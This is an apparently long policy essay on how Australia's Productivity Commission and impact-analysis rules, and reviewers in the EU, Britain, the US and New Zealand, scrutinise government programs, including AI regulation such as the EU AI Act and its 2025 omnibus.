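The NDIS may still have been worthwhile despite the overrun, because supporting 770,000 people does more good than supporting 490,000, and a proper cost-benefit analysis would count that benefit as well as the extra spending. But the overrun has done political damage. Grattan Institute reports that only 42 per cent of Australians think the scheme is good value for money, compared with 79 per cent for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Changes to the NDIS also account for $37.8 billion of the $63.8 billion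 in savings and reprioritisations the government has identified across its budget.

When the Commission's predecessors modelled tariffs, they could draw on long records of prices and trade because tariffs had existed for decades. There was no such evidence of how Australians would respond to a national disability scheme, because they had never had one. A reviewer predicting how developers will respond to a new AI safety rule also lacks this kind of evidence, so it would be sensible to publish a wide range of forecasts and check them within a year or two.

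### Good advice or good timing?

The Commission's supporters can point out that Australia went from being one of the most protected rich countries to one of the least, and that both major parties have largely kept it that way. The work on farm incomes shows one way published figures helped. The NDIS shows that governments will sometimes adopt a large and expensive design from the Commission. Even the bad forecasts count slightly in its favour, because anyone can look up the 2011 estimate and criticise it, while most advice to ministers is never tested this way.

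The Commission's leaders naturally rate its influence highly, but to different degrees. In *Opening Australia to the World* (2024), a Productivity Commission film celebrating fifty editions of its annual review of industry assistance, the Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, says that Australians would have lower living standards without the review. Her predecessor, Michael Brennan, is more cautious. He thinks the debate would have been less well informed without it, but says only that it's "possible" history would have gone differently.

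The case that politics explains the tariff cuts is stronger than either of them allows. Under Fraser, the Industries Assistance Commission kept recommending lower protection for cars and clothing, and protection for both rose. *Australian Trade Liberalisation Policy* (Jones 2016) cites a 1983 government review which found that ministers had increasingly set aside the Commission's reports on particular industries. Under Hawke, tariffs fell although the advice was much the same, so the advice can't explain the difference between the two governments.

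Several other things did change. Hawke took office in March 1983, just after the largest rise in unemployment since the Great Depression. SAIIA (2008), a South African institute, stresses a widespread feeling that the economy had been getting worse since the 1970s. The government floated the dollar, so the currency could fall as tariffs came down, making Australian goods cheaper abroad. Farmers and miners were lobbying for tariff cuts, and the conservative parties stopped opposing them. New Zealand, which had been just as protected, opened its economy in the same period, and Australia's Commission did not cause that.

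Politics explains the timing of the tariff cuts better than the institution does. The Commission's predecessors may still have affected what happened once Hawke was ready to act. His ministers could draw on twenty years of estimates, and a growing number of journalists, farmers and officials already accepted the case for lower tariffs. Without this preparation, a government that wanted reform might have cut tariffs less or in the wrong places, or it might have done exactly the same thing. Leigh interviewed Whitlam, Hawke and other leading figures for *Trade Liberalisation and the Australian Labor Party* and concluded that the intellectual case for free trade had a powerful effect on Labor's leaders. This suggests that arguments mattered, although politicians have some reason to credit a successful reform to persuasion rather than political pressure.

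### Who loses, and what has no price

The most serious criticism of the Commission is that it adds up national gains and pays too little attention to the people who lose. This was clearly true of the Industries Assistance Commission. According to Jones, the 1983 review found that it had ignored an explicit instruction to consider how workers and firms would adjust. A government department and a clothing union said it had also ignored information they sent about what happened to displaced workers.

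The Commission has improved since then. The final report of its car inquiry, *Australia's automotive manufacturing industry* (2014), acknowledges that some workers would end up in worse-paid or less secure jobs, and that the change would be especially hard for older people and those with poor English. The Commission's *Review of National Competition Policy Reforms* examined who gained from the reforms and found benefits for low and high earners in both the city and the country. Jones is unconvinced by this sort of finding. He dismisses an earlier Commission report on competition policy in rural Australia, produced when country towns were losing their bank branches, as a foregone conclusion.

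Economists usually reply that governments should let reform make the country richer and then use taxes and benefits to help those who lose. Anderson makes this argument and notes that inequality in Australia has risen since the early 1980s, but that it has also risen in most other rich countries, including those that reformed less. This offers some reassurance about the country as a whole, but little comfort to a fifty-five-year-old machinist in a town whose factory has closed, unless the government pays the compensation.

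Other losses are hard to estimate. In 1984 the Industries Assistance Commission reported on computers, machine tools and robots. The majority advised Australia to buy new technology from overseas and to encourage what it was already good at. One commissioner, J.L. Sheaffer, dissented at length. He argued that people who work with new technology learn from each other and adopt the next technology faster, so a country that only buys technology may never build up the skill. Standard models of the time mostly left this effect out, and the majority's view prevailed. Had Australia followed Sheaffer's advice, it might have developed a successful computer industry or wasted a great deal of money trying.

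The NDIS is the main evidence that the Commission values benefits it can't price. Its commissioners recommended spending billions of dollars a year on people whose lives would improve in ways that barely affect GDP. They seem willing to give weight to such benefits when the minister asks about them directly, but are more likely to neglect them in an inquiry about productivity, where these benefits are a side issue. None of the four cases involved a rare disaster, so they offer no direct evidence on how the Commission would weigh one.

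### How to tell the explanations apart

Better evidence would show what ministers intended before they received the advice. Cabinet papers, which governments eventually release, could provide it. If ministers planned to keep a subsidy but ended it after reading a critical report, the report probably mattered. If they had agreed to end it before asking for an inquiry, the Commission helped them justify that decision publicly. Historians could compare ministers' earlier plans with their later decisions for dozens of inquiries, including the ones that governments ignored.

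Comparing reviewed policies with unreviewed ones is harder, because ministers choose which policies to refer. A fixed rule would help. If the law required the Commission to review every new industry subsidy above $500 million, researchers could compare programs just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. If governments redesigned or dropped the reviewed programs more often, politics alone would be a poor explanation, unless ministers had trimmed programs to below the threshold to avoid review.

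Testing the criticism about people who lost out requires different records. Tax data can show what displaced workers earned in the ten years after a plant closed, compared with similar workers whose plants stayed open. Checking those losses against the Commission's predictions would show whether it underestimated them, or predicted them correctly and judged the national gain worth it. Better modelling could fix an underestimate, but if the predictions were right, critics would be objecting to a value judgement, which is a matter for Parliament.

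## How urgent programs escape review

Even when nobody asks the Productivity Commission for advice, Australian departments are supposed to analyse major new rules before ministers approve them. This analysis is much quicker than an inquiry, so it should be the check on hasty decisions. But governments can get around it or leave too little time to use it. They did so to different degrees with home insulation, a national broadband network and a minimum age for social media, none of which the Commission stopped.

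### The impact analysis system

An impact analysis answers seven questions, including what the problem is, what else the government could do about it, what the net benefit of each option would be, and how to tell later whether the policy worked. The federal government has required some version of this analysis since 1986.

Until June 2026 the Office of Impact Analysis decided which proposals needed an analysis and rated each analysis as exemplary, good practice, adequate or insufficient. The office was a branch of the Prime Minister's department and had 16 staff in 2024. A poor rating could embarrass a department but did not stop the policy. The national auditor, ANAO, found in 2025 that the office had screened about 3,800 proposals over two years and that 97 of them needed an analysis. Among proposals with more than minor effects, 28 per cent were exempt from the office's assessment. In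 30 cases a department certified that an earlier review had covered the same issues.

The Office of Impact Analysis' *Australian Government Impact Analysis status, 2025-26* (2026) reports that departments met the requirements for 25 of 26 decisions in the year to June 2026. But seven of those 25 relied on earlier reviews, including the one for changes to capital gains tax, and the office did not rate the quality of those reviews. It rated the other 19 analyses, finding 12 adequate and only one, on the water efficiency of commercial ice makers, exemplary. It failed one. The figures also exclude a law on strategic reserves of vital materials because the Prime Minister exempted it.

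Since 1 July 2026 the office has not rated the analyses. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Australian Government Impact Analysis Framework* (2026) lets departments decide whether a proposal needs an analysis and whether the analysis is good enough. The usual analysis is about three pages long. A longer one is compulsory only if the Prime Minister or Cabinet asks for it, or if a mandatory standard would differ from an international one. A deputy secretary, one of a department's most senior officials, must sign each analysis. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Australian Government Impact Analysis Framework Practical Guide for Agencies* (2026) requires the office to publish it with the official's name within five working days of the policy's announcement. Publishing the name may encourage care, but the official works for the department that wants the policy, and the public sees the analysis only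 after the decision.

A new rule needs an analysis if it is likely to change compliance and delay costs by at least $20 million over ten years, or to have effects worth at least $200 million a year. It may also need one if it would affect a particular group unusually severely. A parliamentary committee recommended an AI safety regulator in November 2026, and the duties that regulator would enforce would probably meet the $20 million threshold. Grants to AI companies are less certain to need an analysis, because a subsidy counts only if it would materially affect competition.

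The $200 million test suits ordinary safety rules better than rules against rare disasters. The practical guide values a life at $5.87 million, so a rule to prevent the misuse of prescription medicine would have to save about 34 lives a year to reach $200 million. An official applying this test to frontier AI would need to estimate the average number of lives saved each year, which depends on the unknown probability of a disaster.

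The Prime Minister can waive the analysis for a truly urgent and unforeseen event, or when writing it could reveal a sensitive decision and move markets. National security is not automatic grounds for an exemption, because officials can write a secret analysis and remove the sensitive parts before publication. In March 2020, a single exemption covered all urgent measures against COVID-19.

Under the older rules, a policy that skips the analysis should be reviewed within two years of taking effect. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Post-implementation Reviews* (2026) lists 14 unfinished reviews at the end of June 2026, three of them overdue. One overdue review, due in April 2021, concerns the law that made internet companies remove and report videos of extreme violence, which Parliament passed in April 2019, weeks after the Christchurch mosque attacks. Departments will not complete separate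 reviews of the COVID-19 measures. The office's list of finished reviews, also titled *Post-implementation Reviews* (2026), includes another 14 that departments no longer have to do because the policy has ended or the government has dropped it, although a failed policy may be the one most worth studying. The July 2026 framework calls for departments to plan their own evaluations and does not repeat the two-year deadline.

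### Home insulation

On 3 February 2009, during the global financial crisis, Prime Minister Kevin Rudd announced a $42 billion stimulus plan. It included $2.8 billion to insulate homes, mainly to create work for less skilled people but also to save energy. The Prime Minister's department drew up the proposal with limited input from the environment department, which would run the program. As Padula (2022) recounts in *Best Laid Plans*, environment officials had orders to assess the risks but not to consult the industry.

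The program at first reimbursed householders, but from 1 July 2009 the government paid installers directly, which made claims faster and far more numerous. This main phase started almost five months after the program was announced, and the warnings arrived during those months. The electrical industry's main association says it warned the government about electrical dangers in March, according to ECD Online's *Electrical industry welcomes insulation report from Auditor-General* (2010). In April, state officials warned that such a large program would attract unskilled workers who would do poor work. The environment department then identified risks of fire, injury and fraud in its own assessment, and doubted its capacity to cope.

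The department went ahead on schedule anyway. The official coordinating the stimulus had told it to cut red tape and start work as soon as possible. New installers needed no experience or insulation training, and the number of firms grew from about 200 to more than 10,000. The department had planned to catch problems by inspecting finished roofs, but the inspections started late. Demand peaked at almost two and a half times what the department had expected.

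Three young men were electrocuted while installing insulation under the program, and a fourth died of heat exhaustion. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* also reports 224 house fires, though some fires would be likely after any work on more than a million roofs. The government closed the program on 19 February 2010, 31 weeks into its main phase.

ANAO's 2010 report found that the department's focus on stimulus had overridden necessary risk management. About 29 per cent of the 13,808 roofs inspected by March 2010 had faults, ranging from minor defects to serious dangers. The program had insulated 1.1 million roofs for $1.45 billion and created an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 jobs, or roughly $145,000 to $240,000 per job. These figures overstate the cost per job because the money also bought insulation, but they exclude the $424 million the government expected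 to spend on safety inspections and repairs. New Matilda's *What The Auditor Couldn't See* (2010) viewed the same findings more favourably, arguing that the program had succeeded as stimulus.

A royal commission led by Ian Hanger reported in 2014. Farnsworth's *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014) lists seven failings, including that the government had permitted a "manifestly unsuitable and dangerous" product and relaxed the training requirements. The government had no working inspection regime until after the first death, and it relied on states and employers to enforce workplace safety. According to The Canberra Times' *Risky business*, the commission was the first inquiry to examine wiring rules and reflective foil insulation in detail, and the government should have banned the foil much earlier.

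A six-week review in early 2009 could have found the main dangers, because electricians and state officials already knew about them. It could have recommended trained installers, a ban on foil and working inspections before the July start. But the department also knew about many of the risks, so the review would have been most useful for informing the public and the ministers who could delay the start, though ministers might still have gone ahead.

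Instead, a former senior official, a Senate committee, the auditor, coroners and the royal commission examined the program after the deaths. The auditor's list of earlier reviews includes none by the Productivity Commission.

### The National Broadband Network

In April 2009 Rudd's government announced a $43 billion National Broadband Network to run optical fibre to 90 per cent of homes and businesses over about eight years. It published no cost-benefit analysis, and the Prime Minister exempted the decision from impact analysis. In 2010 the opposition tried to have the Productivity Commission do a cost-benefit analysis, but the government refused. A second set of decisions on the network received an exemption that December. The Office of Impact Analysis dates the published review of the 2009 and 2010 decisions to May 2016, seven years after the announcement.

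By then the new Coalition government had commissioned a cost-benefit analysis from a panel chaired by Michael Vertigan, a former head of two state treasuries. In August 2014 the panel estimated that, compared with building nothing more, finishing the network with fibre to most homes would leave Australians about $2 billion better off, while a cheaper mix of fibre, existing copper wires and cable-television lines would leave them about $18 billion better off. The government had already ordered the cheaper mix in April, so both sides of politics had chosen their technology before seeing the analysis.

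Critics objected that one panel member, the economist Henry Ergas, had long been a prominent opponent of the original network. They also thought the panel had underestimated future demand. It forecast that the typical household would need only 15 megabits per second in 2023, and a low forecast favours a slower, cheaper network. In 2020 the Coalition began paying to replace some of the copper with fibre. This shows how much depended on the forecast, but it doesn't prove the panel wrong, since upgrading later can be cheaper than building too much too early.

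A six-month review in 2009 could have made the same comparison and would have added little time to an eight-year project. It could have shown how much demand would justify the extra cost of fibre to every home, though it could not have settled how much data people would use in 2023. Parliament could then have debated the required level of demand before construction began.

### A minimum age for social media

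Of the three decisions, the social media age law is the closest to an AI safety rule, because it makes technology companies responsible for preventing a harm that is hard to measure. The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024, and the Senate passed it on 28 November. A Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment. The communications department published an impact analysis with the bill, so outsiders had a week to read it and argue for changes.

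The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The public had a day to comment on the rules, and companies had a year to prepare for them, with a compliance deadline of 10 December 2025.

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. One child can have several accounts, so these totals don't show how many children lost access. In AEI's *Is Australian Social Media Age Gating Working*, an American think tank calculates from survey results that around 70 per cent of the under-age users targeted still had access, if the survey is representative. Some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged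 for compliance issues*. (eSafety is Australia's online safety regulator.)

The regulator, eSafety, saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse in January and February 2026 compared with a year earlier. Two months is too short to judge the law, and complaints don't measure sleep or mental health. Biometric Update's *Australian government not posturing with SMMA enforcement efforts* reports that eSafety also found no significant movement to services the law doesn't cover, which was a feared side effect. This may be partly because so many children still have their old accounts.

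By March 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (eSafety, 2026). On 25 March the communications minister changed the definition of a covered platform, tying it more closely to addictive or otherwise harmful features.

In a week, a reviewer could have done little more than list the open questions. Three months might have been enough to find the problem with the definition and to test whether children could get around the age checks. No review could have measured the law's effect on children's health, because no country had yet tried a ban like it. But companies had a year to prepare after the law passed, which left time for a six-month inquiry and for amendments before the law took effect.

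eSafety is doing the evaluation instead, and began on 26 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* (2026). It has been willing to publish unflattering results, but its position is awkward because it also enforces the law it is evaluating.

### Preventing, amending, exposing and learning

A check can prevent a bad program, amend it, expose its faults while the government can still act, or help later governments learn from it.

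| Effect of the check | Home insulation | Broadband network | Social media age law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing | None | None | None |
| Amending | Training for every installer and a ban on foil, a year after the announcement | A cheaper mix of technologies, after a change of government | A new definition of covered platforms, about three months after the law took effect |
| Exposing | Roof inspections, then public inquiries after the deaths | Vertigan panel, five years after the announcement | eSafety's compliance reports |
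| Learning | Royal commission, more than four years after closure | Official review in 2016 | Evaluation under way |

An adviser without a veto will rarely prevent a program that a prime minister has already announced. It is more likely to get the program amended, because ministers can keep what they announced and change the dangerous part. Requiring trained installers and banning foil earlier might have saved lives without ending the insulation program, but the government adopted both measures only just before closing it.

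Exposing a fault helps only if someone with power acts on it. Lessons learned afterwards can help the next program if it resembles the last one, but they don't help people already harmed.

### When delay costs more than error

Rudd's government had good reasons to hurry. Output in advanced economies fell at an annual rate of about 7.5 per cent in the last quarter of 2008, and almost as fast in the next quarter. Stimulus that arrives after a recession does little for people who have already lost their jobs, and it may push up prices. Australian unemployment peaked at about 6 per cent, much lower than in many other rich countries. Economists disagree about how much of the credit belongs to the stimulus rather than to interest-rate cuts and Chinese demand for minerals. Either way, holding up the whole plan for a nine-month inquiry would have been a mistake.

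But the government could have carried out some parts of the plan more slowly than others. The main phase of the insulation program spent about $47 million a week on average. Delaying it by eight weeks would have postponed roughly $375 million of spending, less than 1 per cent of the $42 billion plan. The government could have replaced that money with larger cash payments to households, which don't require anyone to work in a roof. Some installers would have waited longer for work, but many lost it anyway when the program closed early.

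Delay does more harm than error when harm is already growing and the government can easily undo a mistake. It usually does less harm when a mistake is permanent, or when somebody already has the missing information, as the electricians did in March 2009. The broadband network was a poor candidate for haste because it would take years to build and be expensive to change. The age law is harder to judge. If social media was seriously harming children, each month of delay prolonged that harm, but Parliament had already accepted a year's delay for the companies.

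An order to hold back a frontier AI model that might help people make weapons could be worth issuing before a full review. If the fear turned out to be wrong, the government could lift the order, and the main loss would be a few weeks of sales and use. A twenty-year electricity deal is much harder to undo, so it should wait for the review.

A government can also act first and set an expiry date, so that an urgent rule lapses unless Parliament renews it after a review. A promise to review the rule later is weaker. The review of the violent-video law, for example, was more than five years overdue in June 2026, and the law was still in force.

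## Reviewers in other countries and their handling of AI rules

In Australia the Productivity Commission can only advise, and since July 2026 departments have judged their own impact analyses. The European Union's reviewer can send a department's analysis back. Britain's reviewer publishes a pass or a fail, which ministers may ignore. The American reviewer can delay a rule, but it works for the president. New Zealand set up a commission modelled fairly closely on Australia's and closed it after almost thirteen years.

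### A European board that can fail a draft

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes nearly all proposals for EU law. Before the Commission adopts a major proposal, the department in charge sends its impact analysis to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, whose members work inside the Commission. The Board grades the analysis positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department must revise the analysis and resubmit it. If the second opinion is also negative, the Commission's political leaders can still go ahead with the proposal.

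The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a negative opinion on the first draft of the impact assessment for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The department submitted the draft on 18 November 2020 and the Board met to review it on 16 December, according to the Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021). The draft concentrated on the legal form of each option, said little about the content, and dropped some options without explaining why. The Board wanted a firm reason for banning the four practices on the department's list. It also asked how anyone could reliably identify high-risk systems when AI is complex and keeps changing, and whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market.

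The department could have ignored the same questions from an adviser without power. Instead, it resubmitted the analysis in February 2021 and received a positive opinion the next month. The Board noted significant improvements but complained that the analysis still gave no sources for its costs. The negative opinion delayed the AI Act by about three months, and the Board then let it proceed with one of its main complaints only partly answered. Although the analysis clearly improved, it is harder to say whether the law improved too, and the proposal published that April still banned four practices.

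The Board also passed the analysis without a monetary estimate of the benefits. The figures attached to its opinion put the cost of meeting the Act's requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per AI application at the start and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. They list the benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "not quantifiable". This was honest and probably better than an invented number, but it meant the Board could check the department's reasoning without being able to check whether the Act was worth its cost.

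The Regulatory Scrutiny Board treated other digital proposals similarly. It rejected the analysis for the Data Act, a law on sharing data from connected products, partly because it did not explain the costs and benefits well enough (Open Future's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board issues a negative opinion* (2021)). Less than two months later, the Board found the analysis substantially improved and passed it with reservations, its middle grade (Open Future's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board issues a positive opinion with reservations* (2021)). It gave the same grade to the analysis for a proposal on who should pay when AI causes harm (the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022)). The European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

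### The €31 billion dispute

The Board was right to worry about the cost figures, because people were soon quoting very different ones. The study behind the European Commission's analysis put compliance at 17 per cent of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, built on that study and estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, describe as a high-profile US lobbyist. Haataja and Bryson also criticise the Commission's analysis.

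The European Commission estimated that developers of high-risk systems would pay at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million a year for checks. Over five years this comes to between €1 billion and €3 billion, less than a tenth of Mueller's figure.

Much of the gap depends on how many AI systems the rules cover. The 17 per cent applied to high-risk systems, which the European Commission expected to make up only 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems. If companies spend €100 billion on AI, adding 17 per cent to all of it costs €17 billion, while adding it to a tenth costs €1.7 billion. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, answered Mueller that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

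The figures for a single company were just as far apart. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* puts the cost to a small or mid-sized firm using one high-risk system at up to €400,000. The Board's published table implies about €9,000 to €14,500 at the start. The table leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which is a firm's set of procedures for keeping products up to standard, and includes the cost of auditing one only as a daily rate. That probably explains much of the difference. A maker of medical devices already has such a system and would pay much less than a software start-up.

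In March 2026, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) still used the same headline number in arguing for lighter rules on AI in machinery and medical devices. Bonefeld-Dahl, who runs an industry lobby group, wrote that there was no evidence of harm to justify tight oversight. That argument is reasonable for products with a long safety record but weak for rare disasters, which leave no evidence until they happen.

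The European Commission's estimate has not held up well either. It assumed that companies would have technical standards to follow, but neither the standards nor the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were in place on time. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) concludes that these delays made compliance more burdensome than first expected. As with Australia's disability insurance scheme, the forecast was wrong partly because the forecasters expected too much of other public bodies.

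### Duties added after the Board had finished

The Board graded an analysis of a proposal that was quite different from the final law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can amend a proposal heavily. They added a duty on companies to make sure their staff understood AI, which the original analysis therefore did not cover. They also added duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, including extra ones for the most capable models. These developer duties are the Act's rules for frontier AI. The Board never graded an analysis of them, and could hardly have done so in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT came out.

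The European Parliament and the Council have agreed to assess their own large amendments when they think it necessary. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) reports that Parliament used to carry out these assessments sometimes but has stopped, and that the Council never has. It suggests a short template and a simple method for counting costs. These would help in assessing a new reporting duty, but less in assessing a duty meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

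### The 2025 omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change the AI Act before most of it had taken effect. The proposal, part of an "omnibus" package amending several laws at once, had no impact assessment. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains that the changes were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

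Officials instead published a staff paper, European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million a year.

| Proposed change | Saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to train staff in AI | €222.75 million | €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies |
| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are ready | €68–204 million | Costs 34% higher without standards |
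| Move some supervision from national authorities to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer staff overall |
| Simplify paperwork for mid-sized companies | €2.5 million | €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies |
| End registration for some exempt systems | €148,500 | €100 for each of 1,485 companies |

The largest saving depends on officials' guess that the training duty would cost companies an average of €1,000 a year. In a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow the Act early, 36 per cent expected the duty to cost them up to €10,000 a year. Officials reasoned that the average would be far lower because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many firms would train their staff anyway.

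The 34 per cent figure is also doubtful. It comes from the same survey, which had 44 responses, and 40 per cent of those answering this question gave no figure. Officials could have reached 34 per cent only if they counted these companies as expecting no increase. Without them the average is about 57 per cent, which would raise the saving from delay to between €113 million and €340 million. So this error made the proposal look worse than it was. The Board might have caught it if anyone had asked it to review the calculation.

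The staff paper does not estimate how much harm high-risk systems would do to people during the delay. It accepts that the delay could postpone some protection of fundamental rights, but calls this proportionate. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that officials counted the savings and ignored the drawbacks. For example, ending registration saves each company €100 but makes it harder for authorities and the public to find out which systems are in use.

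The European Commission had a reason to hurry. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, when companies would not have known which standards to follow, and a full impact assessment might have missed that date. But there were options to compare, despite the claim that there were none. The proposal tied the start of the rules to the arrival of standards, with a final deadline, and legislators chose fixed dates instead. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they also softened the training duty rather than ending it. Much of the largest saving may therefore never appear.

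Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). They took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The AI Act's timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models |
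| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August, and bans on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who have not consented |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

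AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same dates for the new bans and the stand-alone systems. The omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of frontier models, so the EU rules most relevant to catastrophic risk are already in force.

### What counts as urgent

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined four other proposals that the European Commission rushed out without impact assessments. Two were about people smuggling, one was about companies' sustainability duties and one was about farm policy. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that the Commission's shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. The decision does not cover the AI omnibus.

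The rules allowed exemptions for urgent proposals but did not define "urgent". Officials had applied the word to farmers' protests, geopolitical change and the leadership's priorities. For the sustainability proposal, other departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, recommended defining urgency and recording who asked for each exemption, who granted it and why.

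The European Commission replied in April 2026 with a list of factors to consider, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho found this too vague, with good reason, because politicians can create such a context themselves. When a proposal skips the usual steps, officials must now publish a shorter analysis within three months, which could be too late to influence an urgent law. Anjinho closed the cases in June 2026, unconvinced that the reforms would work, and said she would monitor them.

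Under the April reform, the Board will keep grading major proposals but will only recommend improvements to "targeted" ones, which leave a law's objectives mostly intact. The European Commission argues that this will let the Board review more proposals, including some that nobody checks today. Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) criticises the reform as a break with earlier efforts to strengthen evidence and consultation. A future AI omnibus would probably count as targeted, so the Board could criticise it but not give it a failing grade.

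### Britain's published grades

Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, a group of outside experts set up in 2009, checks departments' impact analyses. It rates them green if fit for purpose and red if not. A red rating embarrasses the minister but does not stop the bill.

The government introduced the Employment Rights Bill, for example, in October 2024, and the committee published its opinion in late November, when Parliament was already debating the bill. The committee rated the overall analysis red, along with 8 of the 23 separate assessments in it. Critics often quoted the rating, so it informed the debate, but it came too late to shape the first version of the bill. The bill became law in December 2025.

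For several years before a reform in 2023, the committee could give an analysis a red rating only for its estimates of costs to business or its treatment of small firms. An analysis of an AI safety rule could therefore have passed with a very weak account of the disasters the rule was meant to prevent. The committee now looks earlier at why the government wants to act and which options it considered. These questions matter more for AI, but Britain's main AI policy in 2023 was a set of principles for existing regulators, with no new legal duties, which left little for a committee that rates proposed regulations to review.

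In December 2024 the UK government consulted on four options for copyright and AI: leaving the law alone, requiring AI developers to get licences, letting them copy works freely for training, or letting them do so unless the owner objects. Ministers said they preferred the last option. Many artists and publishers were furious, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to change a data bill then going through Parliament. In the resulting *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Parliament required ministers to publish an economic assessment of all four options within nine months. This was useful because ministers could not assess only the option they preferred, though it would have been more useful before they had settled on a preference.

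### White House review and the decisions it misses

In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews major rules before federal agencies issue them. A 1993 order by President Clinton requires agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their largest rules and normally gives the office up to 90 days for its review. The office can return a rule for more work, though agencies usually change or withdraw it first.

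This is a stronger power than the Productivity Commission has, but the office serves the president and cannot be expected to challenge a president. The 1993 order also limits the office to agency rules "of general applicability". That leaves out the president's own orders, voluntary agreements and most actions against a single company, which are the forms the American government's main decisions on frontier AI took in 2026.

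In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, from October 2026, argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

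The government made these decisions without publishing an analysis of costs and benefits. Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed public account of how a model could help people carry out cyberattacks might also help attackers. A nine-month inquiry would also have been too slow to inform a withdrawal that lasted nineteen days.

But once the models were back on sale, there was less reason to keep everything secret. The government could have published what kind of danger it feared, what changed before 1 July and what test the next model would have to pass. Other developers could then have prepared for that test, and outsiders could have judged whether the government was treating companies equally, which is hard when it settles each case in private.

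### How New Zealand closed its commission

New Zealand's Productivity Commission opened in 2011 under its own Act of Parliament. It came out of a deal between the governing National Party and ACT, a small free-market party.

The New Zealand Productivity Commission worked on many subjects, including housing, local government, universities, climate policy and immigration. Its 2018 report on moving to a low-emissions economy supported a permanent climate commission, which Parliament created the next year. Ministers had already promised one, so the report probably influenced its design more than the decision to create it. The inquiry closest to AI was *Technological change and the future of work*, which finished in 2020. It concluded that New Zealand's problem was too little new technology rather than too much. That was a sensible reading of the evidence at the time, but it predated the spread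 of large language models.

ACT, which had helped to create the commission, agreed with National after the 2023 election to close it and use its budget for a new Ministry for Regulation. ACT's leader, David Seymour, became the minister. The closure took effect on 29 February 2024.

Some of the New Zealand Productivity Commission's trouble began in 2021, when the Labour government appointed Ganesh Nana as chair and opposition politicians attacked the choice as political. The commission then spent much of its time on persistent disadvantage, a subject closer to Labour's interests than to ACT's. Banks describes a similar case in the state of Victoria. But a different chair might not have saved the commission, because Seymour wanted a regulation ministry regardless and needed money for it.

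The New Zealand Productivity Commission's statute gave it little protection, because the country's Parliament has only one chamber and a government with a majority can repeal an Act within days. An Australian government would also need to pass the repeal through the Senate, which it rarely controls. A reviewer of AI policy in a country like New Zealand would need support from more than one side of politics, because the law alone would not keep it open.

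### Does scrutiny improve decisions?

Researchers have studied the American system most. In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), Hahn and Dudley scored 74 analyses that the Environmental Protection Agency produced under three presidents, all while the White House was reviewing rules. Many left out basic information, such as the net benefits or the alternatives to the rule, and the analyses did not clearly improve over time. The White House office that reviewed the rules could return them, but it let many poor analyses through.

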